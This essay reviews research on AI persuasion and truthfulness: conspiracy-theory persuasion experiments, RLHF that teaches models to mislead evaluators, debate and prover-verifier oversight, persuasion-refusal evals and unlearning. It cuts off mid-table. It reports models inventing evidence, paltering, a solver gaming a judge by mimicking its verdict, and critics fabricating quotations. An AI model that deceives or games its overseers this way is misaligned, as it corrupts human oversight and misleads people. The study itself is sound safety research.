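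On the other hand, a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and people can rarely check it in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a model makes three false claims. Someone who knows little about the topic and has a 5% chance of spotting each one will notice at least one 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), while someone who knows more and has a 40% chance will do so 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Being truthful should therefore help most with people who already know something about the topic.

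Prior knowledge also makes a truth advantage hard to measure. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of two possible answers. People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of true arguments, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the answers right. Compared with that baseline, accuracy was 12.2 points higher when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one.

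Even that comparison is not quite fair, because accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. Roughly speaking, true arguments corrected 41% (12.2 / 29.8) of the answers that would have been wrong, while false arguments led to wrong answers in 22% (15.1 / 70.2) of the cases that would have been right. Whether the data show an advantage for true arguments therefore depends on the measure.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

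One way around this problem is to study people who start near the middle. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. A model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

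The experiments had no control group, so the results are differences in belief before and after the conversation. In earlier studies of this kind, beliefs barely changed among people who talked with a model about something unrelated.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training, and the other two used the standard version. The instructions in the first two experiments allowed the model to invent evidence, while those in the third told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the table of results, a claim counts as false if the fact-checking model rated its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

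| GPT-4o version and instructions | Rise in belief when arguing for, points | Fall in belief when arguing against, points | False claims when arguing for, % | False claims when arguing against, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5 | 11.8 |
| Standard, lying allowed | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Standard, truthfulness rule | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. However, very large changes in belief were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The standard model, which has safeguards, tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them.

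The truthfulness rule cut the rise in belief by more than half and left debunking about as effective as before. The average accuracy of the model's claims rose from 67.5 to 85.6 out of 100 when it argued for a theory, but only from 87.0 to 89.9 when it argued against one.

Some of the effect came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory under the rule, GPT-4o didn't do so. Often it began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. If *x* is the average rise in the other conversations, then

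0.852 × *x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives an *x* of about 7.8 points. So of the total loss of about 7.3 points, roughly 4.1 came from weaker arguments and 3.3 from the model changing sides.

This split is approximate, because the theories GPT-4o would promote under the rule may have had more evidence behind them. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations about those theories, debunking still worked better, but the advantage was modest and uncertain (3.1 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1).

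The researchers did not preregister the third experiment separately, although it repeated the registered design of the second. Its participants were also about 11 years younger on average. This age difference probably did not cause the result, because age did not predict how easily people changed their minds and debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments.

### Misleading with true facts

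A rise of 4.6 points is still a real effect, and the model achieved it with mostly accurate claims. Even when lying was allowed, the model could raise belief without constant falsehoods. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as the overall average. Under the truthfulness rule, belief rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter.

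Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a model could correctly say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, then leave out all the evidence against the particular theory. Another example is the reply to the parent, which mentioned a vaccine's benefits but not the fevers.

Models seem to rarely rely on paltering alone when they are allowed to lie. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which allowed false statements, persuaders misled people without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A rule against false claims may therefore encourage paltering as well as reduce lying, though the two sets of experiments used different topics and mostly different models.

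### GPT-5.2 and three other models

The fourth conspiracy experiment tested four models from different developers and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were instructed to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory, % | Change in belief, points | False claims, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | +23.2 | 40.7 |
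| Grok 4 | 94 | +20.9 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | +16.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | −14.0 | 3.6 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini also debunked theories effectively, lowering belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points. As with GPT-4o, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Claude promoted theories at least as effectively as Gemini with less than half the share of false claims, which suggests that making more false claims does not always make a model more persuasive.

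GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol later did likewise in the False Claim test, often correcting the falsehood it was supposed to support. GPT-5.2 could still persuade, since it lowered belief by 14 points when instructed to raise it.

Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. Promotion had a much smaller effect. The largest increase in the share who would publicly support the theory was 8.8 points, with Claude, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

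The difference appeared even among people whose own beliefs had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that might be false, perhaps because it could damage their reputation. If people post this way in practice, debunking could have an advantage in public discussion even when it has none in changing private beliefs. That advantage would not extend to private decisions, such as a parent's decision to refuse a vaccine.

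False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second conversation rebutted its claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers admitted the deception and corrected it immediately, and someone running a real disinformation campaign would do neither.

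### When people resist a falsehood

The conspiracy experiments used people chosen for being unsure, while Jones and colleagues included people with a wide range of confidence. Their participants first answered 30 questions on topics such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They got only about half right, so, unlike in the quiz, prior knowledge did not favour the truth overall. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer.

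To test for a truth advantage, the researchers combined 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and its earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right. Participants adopted the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% when it was false. This gap depended heavily on how confident they had been in their own answer:

| Initial confidence | Persuaded of the truth, % | Persuaded of a falsehood, % | Truth advantage, points |
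|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83 | 82 | 1 |
| 90% | 77 | 60 | 17 |

These estimates come from a statistical model fitted after the experiments, not from a planned test. They suggest that the truth advantage comes almost entirely from people who are both confident and right. When people were wrong, confidence made them only slightly harder to persuade of the truth.

The advantage also appeared only in conversation. In one experiment, some participants received only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Without feedback on their answers, they accepted 25% of the true messages that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones, compared with 81% and 48% in conversations. A conversation requires the model to give reasons, and someone who knows the topic can find a flaw in them.

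These results fit the conspiracy experiments, because truth should help least when people are unsure of their view. Such people are also the most likely to ask a chatbot. Confidence isn't a reliable safeguard either, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The models may have been more persuasive when arguing for true answers because these were usually the answers they would have given anyway, rather than because the answers were true. If so, a model that had learned a common error might be more convincing when it argued for the error. There is some evidence from human persuaders that truth itself helps, since people were about as successful arguing for the true answer on questions they had initially got wrong (57%) as on questions they had got right (55%).

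The models also lost little trust when they were wrong. Without feedback, a model that had argued for four wrong answers in a row persuaded people on the next question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that had been right each time. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, however, people became about 1.6 points less likely to accept Claude's false arguments with each further question, while their acceptance of its true ones did not clearly change.

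### Whether falsehood makes a model more persuasive

Although GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories better when it could lie, false claims may add much less to persuasion on other topics. In a 2025 study of conversations about political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than those of GPT-3.5, a much older model.

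The researchers also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on each conversation's language model, its training and its instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Fact-checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims, % | 16.0 | 29.7 |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive settings. But the number of accurate claims also rose, from about 5 to about 16. The falsehoods could therefore be a by-product of producing so many factual claims, and the extra accurate claims could account for much of the persuasive effect.

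This would explain why models in the study weren't clearly more persuasive when more of their claims were inaccurate, out of the same total number of claims, or when they were told to fabricate information. The second result is weak evidence, though, because the instruction barely changed how accurate the claims were.

The conspiracy experiments changed the share of false claims much more than the policy experiments did, and models that made fewer false claims were less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The topic probably explains the difference. Most policy proposals have real arguments on both sides, so a model can argue well for either without lying. But there is little real evidence for a false conspiracy theory, so a model that has to be truthful soon runs out of good arguments.

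The conspiracy experiments also suggest that people pay some attention to the content of claims, not only to their number. GPT-4o made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with or without the truthfulness rule, but it was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories under the rule. However, some of the claims it made under the rule may have counted against the theory.

### What a truthfulness rule separates

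A truthfulness rule separates persuading people of true claims from persuading them of false ones. It doesn't change the model's ability to persuade, which was the same in the second and third conspiracy experiments because both used the same GPT-4o. For someone who mainly worries about disinformation, this may be better than weakening persuasion in general. Slowing the AI down in the contest with human experts also reduced how much people felt they had learned, whereas the truthfulness rule left debunking about as effective as before and made the model's claims more accurate.

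The rule was part of the instructions in the experiment, so it works only if whoever controls them chooses to keep it. Without it, the same model would again raise belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote the theories came from its developer and mostly held even when the instructions permitted lying. But the other three models in that experiment promoted the theories readily, and someone who wanted to spread one could choose any of those models.

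The rule to be truthful also depends on the model having accurate information. GPT-4o evidently had enough to make its claims more accurate when told to, but participants' theories included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is harder to settle than whether the moon landings happened. A model with the wrong answer to such a question could follow the rule and still mislead people. If GPT-5.2 had the wrong answer, its tendency to argue against its instructions would also make it harder for a user to hear the other side.

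A rule to be truthful does little to limit persuasion on questions of value. A model arguing for a tax can be right or wrong about who would pay, but whether the tax is worth having depends partly on what voters care about. Two truthful models could argue for opposite sides, and each might persuade nearly as well as it would if allowed to lie. The rule would therefore do little to stop a company from using a chatbot to steer voters towards its preferred policy.

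A rule about individual claims also doesn't prevent a model from selecting true claims that together mislead. A stricter rule could require the overall impression to be accurate too, but someone would have to judge whether it was. In Jones and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they recorded.

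## Training models to convince a judge

An instruction to be truthful works only while it stays in a model's prompt. Training might tie persuasion to truth more lastingly if it made the model better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Safety researchers study training in which a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads what the model writes and rewards it for being convincing. They study it because they expect to oversee models that know more than their overseers do.

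### The gap between right and wrong answers

Suppose a judge reads one answer at a time, with the model's argument for it, and accepts or rejects it. Let *c* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *w* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If half of the answers are correct, then

accuracy = ½ × *c* + ½ × (1 − *w*) = ½ + ½ × (*c* − *w*)

The gap *c* − *w* is the model's truth advantage with this judge. The judge's accuracy depends only on this gap, however high or low *c* and *w* are. The table gives an invented example.

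| | Correct answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % | Gap, points | Judge's accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| After training that widens the gap | 85 | 45 | 40 | 70 |
| After training that narrows the gap | 90 | 80 | 10 | 55 |

Both kinds of training make the model more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. The judge accepts the last model's answers 85% of the time, but its accuracy with that model is little better than chance. A developer who looked only at acceptance rates would prefer that model.

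The levels of *c* and *w* do matter when right and wrong answers are not equally common. If 80% of the answers were correct, the judge in the last row would be right 76% of the time, up from 60% before training, just by accepting nearly everything. Researchers therefore use balanced sets of questions or measures that correct for the imbalance.

### Human feedback and wrong answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a very common form of post-training, people rate a model's replies, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the model then trains to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the gap.

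The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They tried two reward models for the first, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Experienced evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

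| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' errors before and after, % | Wrong answers approved before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models barely became more correct, so we can estimate where the extra approval went by assuming that their correctness did not change. For programs, approval and the evaluators' errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. For questions with the reward based on judgements of arguments, approvals of wrong answers rose by (6.0 + 15.6) / 2 = 10.8 points as a share of all answers, while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8 points. The evaluators ended up right less often than if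 they had guessed.

The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Training also made their incorrect programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

Reinforcement learning itself was not the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

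Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In simulated shopping conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *RLHS* (2025) attributes part of the problem to evaluators usually rating advice before they have seen its consequences. It proposes simulating those consequences before asking for a rating. Replacing human evaluators with a model does not remove the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model's verdict on an answer it has just read is an unreliable guide to correctness when it has no reference answer for comparison.

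### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping the judge by having two equally capable models debate. The models argue for different answers, and each earns a reward if the judge picks its side. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend, making honest argument the best way to win. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it.

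Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy with questions about science fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, but software marked which of their quotations came from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

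The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having each write up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The debaters improved more at arguing for right answers, while the lone consultants improved more at arguing for wrong ones, perhaps because earlier training had already made the consultants good at defending right answers.

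Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a debater's rating is *g* points higher when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one, a judge of a debate between two copies of it should be right with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

A rating gap of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. As with single answers, accuracy depends only on the gap, so raising both ratings by 500 points would not change it.

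The consultancy result was partly due to the AI judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If *c* and *w* average 90%, then *w* is at least 80% and the gap is at most 20 points, so the judge can be right at most 60% of the time, whatever the consultant writes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) repeated the comparison with a better calibrated judge and models actually trained to debate. Judge accuracy still rose with stronger debaters but not with stronger consultants.

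Both experiments hid the text from the judge, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge quotations from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, most of which had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when there was a hidden text. On the other tasks, debate gave little or no help to judges weaker than the debaters. More persuasive debaters also improved judges' accuracy less than in the earlier study.

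Kenton and colleagues also found that when the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Debate with newer models and human judges

With stronger models, debate sometimes helps even when the judge can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Judges rejected right solutions about as often as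 before.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and concludes that the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

The newest evidence from people is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They had about half of the participants start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still close to guessing between two statements, while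 a single AI expert left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several people's votes were combined and weighted by their confidence, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges in the same study benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters because training needs so many judgements that the judge usually has to be a model.

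### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments asked already trained models to debate and did not train them on the results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash through debate on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model wrote a solution and, in a separate role, a critique of it. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

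Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while the share of correct ones fell. The solver learned to add comments that looked like the judge's own verdict. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. Staying near the peak is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

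The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew very long and it won almost every time. Limiting them to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote false accusations in capital letters. Replies from the solver partly made up for the weaker judge. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because only attacks were rewarded.

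A further test bears directly on whether persuasive ability can be separated from competence. The researchers used the right answers to train the critic on two tasks. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the true verdict. Being able to recognise the truth did not make the critic good at convincing the judge of it, although this may be partly because the judge was stubborn or erratic.

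### Provers and a small verifier

Another approach has no opponent answering in the same conversation. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and each round had two steps:

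1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The larger model, the prover, practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned one for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

The first aim is completeness, which means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. The second is soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it. In the formula, completeness raises *c* towards 100% and soundness lowers *w* towards 0%.

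As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people who had 45 seconds to check each of its solutions also judged them more accurately. Training against a small model therefore made the solutions easier for people to check, though nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at checking them. In this case, the ability to solve problems was separate from the ability to explain the solutions. But a model that solves problems and can't show its reasoning is of little use to anyone who wants clear explanations without persuasion.

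The model trained to write checkable solutions was less accurate, at about 60% compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) suggests a way to avoid it. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answers. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a single model that had to do both jobs. They used small, older models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. If the method works on current models, the legibility tax comes largely from asking one model to solve and explain at the same time.

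### Does this build a general persuader?

Critics can object that such training produces a skilled persuader that is honest only under the conditions of the game. This worry is serious in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment because the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts. Anyone who had the model and the sneaky prompt could use them to produce convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting the errors in these solutions as training went on. Debate can have a similar effect when researchers assign the sides, because a model then practises defending wrong answers half the time.

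Supporters can reply that false claims lose reward when a model faces an opponent or a good verifier. In the Old Bailey game, the small models playing prosecutor only had to convince a juror, and they learned to invent evidence. A rival with the same case file could have pointed out each invention, and the prosecutor would have lost its reward. Training with a critic gives this reply some support. Late in training, the solver no longer posed as the judge, even though it wrote its solution before the critic responded. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first but gradually returned to correct solutions, since this was the easier way to win.

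*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* supports the reply on a small scale. For each of ten programming questions, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) chose from up to 20 solutions the one most likely to convince the judge. When the judge worked alone, this made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect.

The reply is convincing about unintended dishonesty if the critic is capable and the judge checks what the critic writes. It is less convincing about misuse, because people who use the finished model have no critic to help them, and a new prompt or a little more training could change the model's aim. Developers could reduce the risk by training the deceptive role in a separate model and never releasing it. This is feasible, since Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to test their verifiers. The helpful model would still be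 good at convincing people, but it would have had less practice at convincing them of falsehoods.

At best, these methods make a model's persuasiveness depend more on whether the model is right. They don't produce a model that explains well but persuades badly.

### Where the right answers come from

Prover–verifier training needs known answers throughout, because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. Debate training can work without them, but a developer still needs some to tell whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Developers can get them easily from mathematics problems with known results, programs with thorough tests, and logic puzzles with a single solution. They can also use questions about a fixed text if careful readers have agreed on the answers.

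Even in these areas, the check has to be thorough. A program can pass two simple tests and fail the rest, which is how Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer, so training on final answers does not guarantee a sound explanation.

Many factual questions outside these areas have right answers that are slow or expensive to establish. Finding out how often a vaccine causes a fever, or who ends up paying a tax, takes months or years. Khan and colleagues expect debate on such questions to need trusted evidence, such as quotations from published studies or experimental data. Without it, a debater on the wrong side could make up a consistent story that the judge cannot check. Arcadia Alignment, the group behind the experiment with ten programming questions, worries that on questions like these, training will make models compelling faster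 than it makes them accurate.

Whether the tax is worth having has no agreed right answer, so *c* and *w* are undefined and there is no gap to widen. Rewarding models for winning a voter's support on such a question would train them only to persuade.

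## Refusing to persuade and lacking the ability to persuade

Training with a judge makes models more convincing. A developer who wants a less convincing model can train it to refuse requests to persuade, or can try to remove the ability. At first, neither model will persuade anyone. But the model trained to refuse still has the ability, so someone who rewords the request or trains the model further only has to get past the refusal.

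### What models will argue for

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures only a model's willingness to persuade. A reply counts as an attempt if it seems intended to influence what someone believes or intends to do, whether or not it works.

The test has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful. A model is told to persuade a simulated user, whose initial belief in the claim is at most 20 out of 100. GPT-4o then labels each reply as an attempt to persuade or not. Three researchers also labelled a sample of replies, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time.

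Every model argued for the harmless claims. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused any requests about controversial issues or undermining human control. The models differed more on the 100 most harmful acts, which included torture and human trafficking, but about half of the models still often tried to persuade. GPT-4o argued for 59 of these acts, but refused all 100 times when the researchers asked it to help carry them out. It had evidently learned in training that the acts were harmful, but this did not stop it from recommending them to someone else.

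FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that updated models made far fewer attempts to persuade after it told the developers about these results. The improvement did not last at every company. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for fewer than 10% of the most harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

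Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on how much it reasoned before replying, falling from about 90% at the low setting to 25% at the high one. The model had the same parameters at both settings, so the lower rate does not mean it had lost the ability to persuade.

In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but the tests did not establish that it was more effective. Its odds of changing people's beliefs were about twice those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference could have been due to chance. Measuring ability takes many more people than measuring willingness, and automated scoring is a poor substitute for human participants. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, their automated evaluator identified the right level only 1% or 2% of the time.

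A low APE score is therefore not evidence that a model is bad at persuading. Models that often refused to argue for falsehoods, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the nine-test study and GPT-5.2 in the conspiracy experiments, were very persuasive when they did argue. Further training can also remove a model's tendency to refuse.

### A standard for removal

A strict standard for removing an ability is that restoring it should cost about as much as creating it in a similar model that never had it. This can be written as a ratio:

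restoration ratio = cost of restoring the ability / cost of creating it

Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of computation to teach a skill to a model that lacks it. If an edited model regains the skill after 10 hours, the ratio of relearning time to learning time is 0.01, and the edit mostly hid the skill. If it also needs 1,000 hours, the ratio is 1, and the edit left nothing that would speed up relearning. An edit with a lower ratio can still be worthwhile for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because outsiders cannot freely change its parameters.

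For persuasion, the ratio could be misleading by itself, so a developer would also need to know how much training it takes to regain the ability. Small models have learned to persuade better from a few thousand claims and a simulated listener. If any model that explains things well can learn to persuade in an afternoon, a model that had completely lost the ability could also regain it in an afternoon. Removing the ability would then protect hardly anyone, even though the ratio would be 1.

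### Leaving material out of the training data

The most direct way to keep an ability out of a model is to never teach it. To do this, developers run a classifier over the training text, discard what it flags, and train a new model on the rest.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports one of the strongest results for filtering training data. It removed biology text that could help someone build a weapon, and the resulting models knew little about the dangerous topics but kept their general abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (roughly 2,000 books) designed to restore the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as taking orders of magnitude more computation to undo than methods applied after training.

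The main loss from discarding whole documents is the harmless text in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reduces this loss by filtering individual tokens instead. With this method, larger models lost more of the unwanted ability than smaller ones, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. According to *DETER* (2026), the method also still works despite some labelling errors if the developer uses enough computation.

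To filter persuasion out of the training data, a developer would have to decide what counts as persuasion. Advertisements and campaign speeches are obvious candidates, but court judgments, scientific papers and restaurant reviews also give reasons for a conclusion. A filter based on the labels from the audit of everyday advice would discard nearly two-thirds of the audit's human-written Reddit comments. Removing only advertisements and campaign speeches would still leave the model many arguments to learn from.

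Another approach keeps the unwanted material in the training data but trains the model to store what it learns from that material in one part of the network, which the developer then deletes. *DETER* notes that one such method, SGTM, can outperform filtering when the labels are imperfect. Labels for persuasion would certainly be imperfect, so this would be useful, but only if the model could still explain things without the deleted part.

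### Unlearning after training

Training a large model again is expensive, so many researchers try to change a finished one. They collect a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Further training then minimises a combined error:

*L* = *a* × *L*(forget) + *b* × *L*(retain)

Here *L*(forget) is high while the model still has the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, and *L*(retain) is high if the model has changed in other ways. The weights *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims.

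In one version, researchers push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction whenever it reads text from the forget set. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a random direction to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these topics fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 55.9%.

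With a direction linked to positive sentiment, the model forgot the hazardous knowledge about as well, but the share of negative texts it recognised as negative fell from 82.5% to 43.9%, compared with 77.1% for the random direction. The researchers caused this side effect on purpose, but it shows that making a model forget one thing can also change it in an apparently unrelated way, with little sign of the change in a test of general knowledge.

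Persuasion is something a model does, so the closest comparison is with unlearning a behaviour. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, worked on models that know the right answer but affirm a user's mistake when their instructions tell them to be agreeable. Their method had three steps:

1. They asked a model the same question with and without pressure to deceive.
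2. They kept the cases in which it told the truth without pressure and said something false under pressure.
3. They trained it to give its own honest answer under pressure too.

This nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also began to ignore legitimate instructions. Tang and Khanna then developed a second version, PACT, in which the model's reasoning starts with a statement that it is under pressure and will not give in. PACT also trains the model to follow ordinary instructions and keep harmless secrets, such as a surprise party. The table shows the results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

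| | Original model | Trained on honest answers | PACT |
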